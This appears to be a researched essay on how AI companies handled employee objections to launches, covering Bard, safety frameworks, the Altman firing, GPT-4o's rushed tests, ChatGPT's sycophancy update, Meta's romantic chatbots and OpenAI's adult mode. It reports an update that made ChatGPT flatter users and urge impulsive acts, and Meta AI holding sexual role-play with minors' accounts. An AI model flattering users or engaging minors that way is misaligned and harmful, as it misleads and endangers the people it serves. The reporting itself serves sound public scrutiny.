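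An employee classified the problem as "sev 2", serious enough to page engineers at night and have them work through the weekend. Another internal document warned that Q might give customers outdated security information that put their accounts at risk. Amazon had promoted Q as more secure than consumer chatbots, so a leak would have undermined its main selling point.

Amazon replied that employees were sharing feedback through the usual channels, which was "standard practice", and that it had identified no security issue from that feedback. After Platformer published its article, the company added that Q "has not leaked confidential information". The documents show that employees believed there had been a leak, but don't prove that one occurred. An employee may have mistaken an invented data center location for a real one, or Amazon may have defined "confidential" narrowly.

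Amazon's staff had one advantage over Google's, because a severity rating determines how quickly engineers should respond, whether or not an executive agrees. But the rating only commits the company to repairing the fault. Nothing in the leaked documents suggests that it required anyone to consider withdrawing the preview.

### Weighing Google's defense

Amazon's reply also works as a defense of Google. Companies ask employees to test products in order to hear their complaints, and a test by 80,000 people that produced no alarming reports would be suspicious. A Google spokesperson said testing and feedback from staff and outsiders were important to improving Bard, according to TechRadar's *Google CEO enlists entire company to chat up Bard AI*. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

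The number of complaints is therefore weak evidence against the launch. It would be more useful to know whether Google fixed the faults testers reported and then asked the same questions again, but neither Bloomberg nor the Times reported such a retest. If Bard gave safe answers about diving by March 21, the testing had worked as intended. The reviewers' finding is stronger evidence than the early complaints because the reviewers wrote it in March and took Bard's safeguards into account.

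The reviewers could have been right about the danger even though Bard caused no known disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people use Bard in its first weeks, and one in 1,000 asks a question to which a wrong answer could cause serious injury. If Bard answers dangerously one time in 10, and one in 1,000 people who receive such an answer act on it without checking, the expected number of injuries is 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance that nobody is hurt. With 100 million users, the expected number rises to 10. A launch with no known injuries is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot is safe enough for a much larger audience. A person injured after following a chatbot's advice might also never report where the advice came from.

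A launch that goes well despite a warning can make the next warning easier to ignore. Metcalf and colleagues compare technology companies with NASA before the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In the sociologist Diane Vaughan's analysis, NASA's engineers and managers repeatedly saw evidence of a problem and developed procedures that let them treat it as acceptable. Metcalf and colleagues add that NASA at least had a clear idea of which losses were intolerable, while technology companies have no such formal boundary.

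Pichai's comment to CBS, reported by Fortune, that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem" was a better argument for the launch than the lack of a disaster. Google therefore had to accept some errors, but it could have separated ordinary errors from dangerous ones. It had already told employees to flag medical and financial advice, and it could have limited Bard to its trusted testers until the chatbot reliably declined or safely answered a fixed list of hazardous questions. Reviewers could then have checked the results, and executives could have justified the launch without calling Bard an experiment.

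## 2023 and 2024: companies write release rules and OpenAI's are tested

When two reviewers concluded that Bard wasn't ready, Google had no published rule for how such a finding should affect a launch. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, each published a safety framework containing such rules, but only for the most dangerous capabilities. During those months, OpenAI's directors fired and then reinstated its chief executive, and its staff complained that the company had rushed the first big test under its new framework.

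### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

A developer writing a safety framework first names something a model might do that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. By "catastrophe", Anthropic (2023) meant an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that could not happen without it.

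The developer then sets a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic put Claude 2, its chatbot at the time, at level 2, because any dangerous information it gave was either available elsewhere or too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or if it completed half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

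Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model that just missed triggering one test would reach two thirds of the dangerous amount by the next. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, which would have left no margin if its tests had also triggered at a sixth of the dangerous amount. OpenAI chose to test after every twofold increase.

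Testers also have to measure what a model could do without its safeguards, because someone who stole the model could remove them. OpenAI therefore planned to test versions fine-tuned for misuse as well as the version it meant to release.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. They scored each model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards kept its score at medium or below, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

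For example, a model would score high if it gave meaningful help in making a biological weapon to anyone who had taken an introductory biology course. OpenAI could train it to refuse such requests, or offer it only to trusted customers, until the second score fell to medium. A restricted release could therefore count as a safeguard. Anthropic also allowed a dangerous but useful model to be released to a few vetted users, such as cancer researchers. Before any wider release at level 3, it required that leading experts try for many dozens of hours on each subject to get help from the model that could lead to a catastrophe, and that they fail.

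### Who decides

The last step is the decision, and here the first versions differed most.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Nobody named; a Responsible Scaling Officer reports on compliance | Safety Advisory Group | Nobody named |
| Who decides on a release | Nobody named | The chief executive or a delegate | Nobody named |
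| Who can reverse the decision | Nobody named; the board approves changes to the policy | The board of directors | Nobody named |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay the release | Hold the release until the score falls to medium | Pause, or take other steps such as more precise tests |

OpenAI's rules were the clearest about who decides, and they put the chief executive in charge. The chief executive's team appointed the Safety Advisory Group, which was supposed to recommend measures that disrupted the company as little as possible without compromising safety. Leadership could also decide without the group, which OpenAI said had no power to "filibuster". Some directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. The rules required staff to send directors the documents without waiting to be asked, and the directors could reverse a decision.

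Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies. Both received quarterly reports on any failures to follow the policy. These provisions gave the directors control over the rules but did not specify who would apply them to a particular chatbot. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set out thresholds and safeguards but named no decision-maker. The company hoped to implement it by early 2025.

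### Everyday errors stay outside

None of these frameworks would have prevented the release of the imaginary chatbot described earlier, which sometimes recommended adult doses of a painkiller for small children. The frameworks are based on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which this chatbot doesn't have, and they don't account for how often a model is wrong.

Such errors can still do great harm. In an invented example, 100 million people ask a chatbot a medical question in a year, one in 100 gets a dangerous answer, and one in 500 of those people dies after following it. That would be 2,000 deaths from a model that might score low in every category OpenAI tracked. Ziosi and colleagues describe established safety standards as defining risk by the probability and severity of harm, so reviewers using those standards would have to count these deaths.

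The companies left problems such as misinformation, bias and hallucination to other teams and rules. Anthropic listed misinformation, bias and toxicity as separate work. For models like Claude 2, it promised to publish the model's limits and a usage policy, give users a way to report bad replies, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and use software to detect such requests. OpenAI also treated hallucination as separate work. OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor models in use and pass on what they learn to the teams working on earlier stages. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind's framework was meant to complement Google's existing practices, including the AI Principles.

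Persuasion was a partial exception, since OpenAI would have had to hold back a model that could sway a whole country. But the new frameworks gave almost no support to an employee with a complaint like those about Bard's diving advice, because they set no rate of false or harmful replies at which a company had to delay a chatbot's release.

### The safety board and the firing of Sam Altman

Before OpenAI had a framework, it had a rule that the Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft would review releases. The directors had two reasons to doubt that the company followed this rule. One was the test in India. The other was that Altman claimed three approvals for additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner found only one.

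A third dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. According to a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, summarized by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model didn't need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. In May 2026 she gave sworn testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the lawyers, she said "no", Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

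Murati's firsthand evidence is stronger than the secondhand reports about India, but it concerns what Altman said about the review and doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Even thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, thought that skipping the review was "not crazy" and that the offense was misrepresenting the lawyers.

On November 16, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted on a video call to fire Altman. They were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Sutskever and Murati had sent sympathetic directors large files of evidence. Some of the complaints were unrelated to releases. Altman had owned OpenAI's investment fund without telling the board. He had also reportedly told Sutskever, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an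 article Toner had written. In public, the directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid".

People still disagree about whether the crisis was about safety. The month after the vote, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that it was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Yet in 2024 she complained of inaccurate safety information on "multiple occasions", Silicon UK reported. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found no AI safety concern that required replacing Altman (Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). OpenAI didn't publish a report of the review, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached its conclusion.

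All three statements can be true at once. A director who thinks every current model is harmless still needs to know which ones have passed review. If the chief executive's account is unreliable, the director can't find out.

Altman returned within days, after employees and Microsoft took his side, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against him but wanted him to stay. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The Preparedness Framework appeared a month later and let the board reverse the chief executive's release decisions, though any director considering this knew that Toner and McCauley had left the board after overruling Altman.

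KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with Altman in May 2026 and that Musk planned to appeal. Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati about the lawyers.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework, according to an article in the Sun Journal. Testers compressed the evaluation into one week despite complaints from employees.

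The details come from a Washington Post investigation based largely on accounts from unnamed staff. Three people said members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that OpenAI sent out launch party invitations before testing began.

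OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful" for employees. An unnamed member of the team that ran the tests said there had been enough time to complete them, according to Futurism. The team's representative also called the timing "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

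The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Staff finished the tests under pressure in about a week. Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass but objected that OpenAI was treating its new rules as an afterthought. Rosie Campbell objected to the test of GPT-4 in India on similar grounds.

A week may be enough to run a fixed list of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result and almost none to build a safeguard and test the model again. OpenAI's leaders chose the launch date before they had the results, which is stronger evidence than the party invitations, since a company can cancel a party.

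### What a rule adds when the date comes first

A test can prevent harm only if it finds the danger and the company then changes its plans. Suppose 50 planned launches involve a model with a dangerous capability, and each week of testing has a 40% chance of finding it. One week of tests would find 20 of the 50, and three weeks would find about 39 (1 − 0.6³ is 78%). If executives move the launch date for only half of the dangers found, the one-week test stops 10 dangerous launches. A company with the same written rule that tests for three weeks and always moves the launch date when it finds a danger would stop about 39.

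A fixed deadline weakens a release rule by shortening the tests and making executives reluctant to act on the results. The rule still does some good, because somebody has to run the tests and record the scores. An executive who releases a model scored "high" must also either break a public promise or argue that the score is wrong, which Google's executives did not have to do when they launched Bard.

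Written release rules also help staff who object to a launch, because they can say the company didn't follow its own procedure, which others can check, instead of only giving their opinion that the launch feels rushed. The person who told the Post that OpenAI had "failed at the process" could say so only because OpenAI had written one down. But outsiders needed someone to leak the story, and the White House could only say that President Biden expected companies to keep their voluntary commitments.

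OpenAI could have protected the tests by announcing a launch date only after the Safety Advisory Group had seen the results, or by setting a minimum testing period. Its 2023 framework specified when to test but not how long a test had to last.

### Jan Leike resigns

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the same month GPT-4o launched. He and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

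Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker, in an article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, that the team got between 1% and 2%. If so, it received at most a tenth of what OpenAI had promised. A researcher on the team said most of what it got was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

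Leike said he left because it had become clear that management didn't intend to give his team the promised resources, Fortune reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by publicly explaining the company's overall strategy. OpenAI then disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

His objection was about resources, and he wasn't trying to stop a particular launch. But researchers need processors to study how a model might deceive its testers or escape its safeguards. A company can hold back that work by providing too few processors, without overruling anyone, and reviewers then won't see the problems that the missing experiments might have found.

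Within weeks OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The chief executive therefore both approved releases and led a body meant to oversee them. He left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair (Fortune, 2024). The other members included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman.

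### The non-disparagement agreements

Leike criticized OpenAI openly when he left, but many former employees had reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company or disclose that the agreements existed. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth more than everything else they owned.

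Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was embarrassed by the provision, and that the company would fix it. OpenAI later released most former employees from the promise, but the agreements had already distorted the public record. Because former employees risked losing their vested shares if they criticized the company, outsiders could learn very little from their silence about its launches.

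### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. Those who signed by name included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, who had all criticized how OpenAI released its models.

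They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Laws protecting whistleblowers usually cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signers was legal. They made four requests of the companies:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish critics by withholding money or shares they have earned.
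2. Set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff can raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI agreed that debate was important and said employees already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline run by the company meets only part of the second request, because it doesn't reach anyone outside. In September 2023, Anthropic had promised to create a way to report breaches of its policy, with anonymous feedback, by the time it reached level 3. That process would also be internal and would cover only those breaches.

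The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept because an employee who misjudges a risk could publish information that helps attackers or rivals, and the company can't undo the disclosure. The signers tried to limit this risk by making publication a last resort, but somebody has to decide when the other channels have failed. A company with that power can keep an objection in review until after the launch. If the employee decides, the limit depends on one person's judgment.

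The signers didn't ask for a veto over launches. If OpenAI had granted all four requests before May 2024, the testers of GPT-4o could have taken their complaints to a regulator without fear of losing their shares, but the company's leaders could still have launched the model on the same day.

### If a rival releases first

In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group still recommends safeguards, leadership can still approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Under a new provision, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe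 harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning resembles the case for releasing GPT-2 after the Brown students published their copy, except that OpenAI could now also lose customers to a less careful competitor.

The argument works best for determined attackers, who will use whichever chatbot has the weakest safeguards. It works less well for people who would misuse a chatbot only if the one they already had made it easy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival with 10 million users drops its safeguards and OpenAI, with 500 million different users, follows. The number of people with easy access to the dangerous capability rises from 10 million to 510 million. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival, and the more protective it stayed, the smaller that increase would be.

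Anthropic had rejected much of this reasoning in 2023. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it assessed a model's danger as if other companies' language models did not exist, so a rival's dangerous release would not justify one by Anthropic. It allowed for loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

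OpenAI's provision also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival's system is high-risk and has comparable safeguards, when it has a commercial reason to decide in its own favor. In February 2026, safety experts and OpenAI disagreed about how to interpret the framework. GPT-5.3-Codex had become the first OpenAI model to reach "high" risk in cybersecurity, and the experts said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them in that case, according to Fortune (2026).

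## 2025 to early 2026: objections to chatbots that flatter users or play romantic roles

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company's Preparedness Framework, revised the same month, didn't cover this fault because it dealt with catastrophic risks. By then, Meta employees had been objecting for more than a year to chatbots that played romantic roles, sometimes with minors. OpenAI's advisers soon opposed a plan for erotic chats. Such objections are harder to prove than a complaint about dangerous diving advice, because each reply may look harmless by itself and the user may enjoy the conversation.

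### How user ratings made GPT-4o more flattering

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI had launched in 2024 after a hurried week of safety tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. This included endorsing their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

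OpenAI first trains a chatbot on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the chatbot's behavior.

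The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward replies that agree with them. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, including to the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. It concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

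An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the honest reply's total is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher when *w* exceeds one third. Suppose *w* starts at zero and three changes each raise it by 0.12. Each change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, but together they raise *w* to 0.36, and training then favors flattery. OpenAI tested its actual changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

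### A favorable trial and uneasy testers

Before launch, OpenAI also ran offline evaluations, in which the combined model answered fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

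Next came an A/B test, in which a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

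The last check was an informal "vibe check", as OpenAI calls it. Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether its replies seem helpful and respectful. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

The update had scored well in tests and its trial had succeeded, but a team at OpenAI disliked the result. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

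The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had said the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts can be true if the team named the problem in the channel but not in its formal test results. Then the people who made the decision may have received a vaguer objection than the one the testers had.

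Earlier chatbot tests missed rare failures because they included too few conversations. In this trial, flattery counted as a success, because users who enjoy it give a thumbs-up and return the next day. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI also had some evidence that frequent use could be a bad sign. In fall 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes. But it means a rise in daily use isn't enough to show that an update is good for people. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure, saying that people return because ChatGPT is useful.

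The testers did not quantify their worry, and OpenAI gave it too little weight. A doubt can justify a delay even if it is probably mistaken. Two more weeks of testing might, for example, cost $1 million and prevent $20 million of damage if the testers were right. The delay would then be worthwhile if they had more than a 5% chance of being right. OpenAI could also have measured the problem, since Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

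### Back to an earlier version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users immediately complained of absurd praise. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

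The previous version, GG, also flattered users. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its improvements in math, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

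The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have become ill anyway. The HH update was the default for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the cases. This suggests that the problem was wider than one update, and that going back to the earlier version, GG, could not solve it.

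OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' judgment even when A/B tests look good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for users who volunteered to give detailed feedback. These rules covered everyday faults that the Preparedness Framework left out. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers had to object or who could overrule them, so a product team could still dismiss an objection as too weak.

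### The chatbot rules that Meta approved

At Meta, reviewers had approved some of the behavior that staff objected to. In August 2025 Reuters revealed the company's internal chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's assistant, Meta AI, and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' republication of the Reuters article, quotes a rule that allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

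The document prohibited chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a further ban on describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Chatbots were also not supposed to encourage crime or give definitive medical advice. But the document allowed them to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make false claims about a living person if they labeled the claims as untrue.

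According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. It had not revised other passages that Reuters questioned, and it declined to release the new version.

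Stone didn't explain how the passages had passed the review. The reviewers may have read the examples and accepted them, which would mean they applied a terrible standard. Or they may have approved a very long document without noticing the examples, in which case their approval is poor evidence that anyone had checked the rules. Either way, the written rules weakened later objections, because a tester who saw a chatbot flirting with a child could not report it as a breach.

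The document's purpose may have contributed to the problem. According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies, only acceptable ones. A reviewer who has to decide what is tolerable will approve more than one who has to decide whether a product is good for a 13-year-old.

### What Meta's staff had warned about

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025) traced the looser rules to a 2023 hacker conference where competitors tried to make companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also more boring. Product managers afterward told staff that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was upset that they were being too cautious, according to people familiar with the episode. Meta then made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play.

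Staff warned that this would let minors take part in sexual role-play and let adults do so with chatbots posing as minors. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic chatbots with underage personas for adults. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block them. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that these messages became public in January 2026 in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In another email, Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, wrote, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for".

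The evidence about Zuckerberg's role is mixed. According to a February 2024 message, he thought Meta should block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage personas for romance. He also wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed", according to a summary of a meeting that month. In March an employee wrote that staff had asked for parental controls, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". The filing contains no messages from Zuckerberg himself, so it shows only what colleagues believed he wanted. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents", and said they showed that Zuckerberg had directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users.

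According to The Wall Street Journal, staff could not ban romantic conversation because of Zuckerberg's wishes, so they asked for narrower limits. He initially vetoed a proposal to restrict companion chatbots to older teenagers. Late in 2024, after staff enlisted more senior executives, he agreed to bar registered teenage accounts from chatbots that other users had created. A Meta spokesman denied that he had resisted safeguards. Meta AI, which could also engage in sexual role-play, remained open to everyone aged 13 and over.

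The Journal then held hundreds of test conversations over several months. Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and when it refused, testers could often continue by asking it to return to an earlier scene. Meta called the tests manipulative and said the use they described was "hypothetical". But a Meta employee had written that the chatbot would break its rules "within a few prompts" even if the user claimed to be 13. The tests show that a determined teenager needed little skill to have such conversations, but not how many teenagers had them.

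After the Journal shared its findings, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play. In May, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published a letter to the company that cited the Journal's article and said nearly a billion people a month were using Meta AI. Senator Edward Markey's office later published a letter complaining that Meta had not answered serious questions about young people's mental health. Markey had first written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023, before Meta released its companions.

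In January 2026 Meta suspended all teenage access to its AI companions while it built a new version. The New Mexico trial was due to start the next month.

### OpenAI's plan for an adult mode

OpenAI employees had already debated erotic chatbots in 2020. Replika, an app that offers AI companions, was using OpenAI's technology, and many users had fallen in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing guidance about eating disorders and suicide. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was foreseen."

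The issue returned after OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August 2025. It agreed with users less readily and challenged delusions, but some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

That same month, Altman announced that "erotica for verified adults" would arrive in December, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less enjoyable for many people without such problems. After critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described this defense as defiant.

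His announcement surprised his staff. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside advisers on wellbeing only hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. In January 2026 all eight advisers opposed the plan. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI told the advisers it intended to go ahead.

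Employees raised related concerns, including compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. Nobody had good estimates of these harms. The risk to minors was easier to measure, because OpenAI's age-prediction system, which estimates a user's age from behavior, had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would give up to 12 million of them access to the adult mode. If one in 20 of those tried it, that would be up to 600,000 minors.

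OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The company could have exposed fewer minors by treating every user of uncertain age as a minor, but that would have shut out more adults or made them prove their age. Limiting the mode to text, as OpenAI planned, would not have reduced emotional dependence, since people become attached to a chatbot through conversation.

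### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, had opposed the adult mode before the advisers met. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which draws on the Journal's reporting, OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence.

Unnamed people told the newspaper that OpenAI had accused Beiermeister of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation that she had discriminated against anyone "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and had left for reasons unrelated to any concern she had raised at the company, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

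Outsiders can't tell from the order of events which account is right, because an employee who opposes a product may also face an unrelated complaint, and a company that wants to remove a critic may look for another reason. They would need to see the complaint and how OpenAI investigated it. Even if the two matters were unrelated, colleagues who knew only that she had opposed the adult mode and then lost her job might have become more cautious about objecting, particularly as whistleblower laws may not cover objections to a lawful product.

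### From delay to an indefinite hold

Opposition continued after she left. OpenAI had already moved the launch of adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March it postponed the launch again without setting a date. A spokesperson said that "getting the experience right will take more time" and that other improvements had priority, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

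In late March the company put the plan on hold indefinitely. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company told the Financial Times it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI had trained its models to avoid explicit material, and engineers struggled to reverse this safely. They also said that models trained on data with sexual content wrote about illegal acts as well. A former senior employee said the issue had contributed to their decision to leave, according to Business Today (2026).

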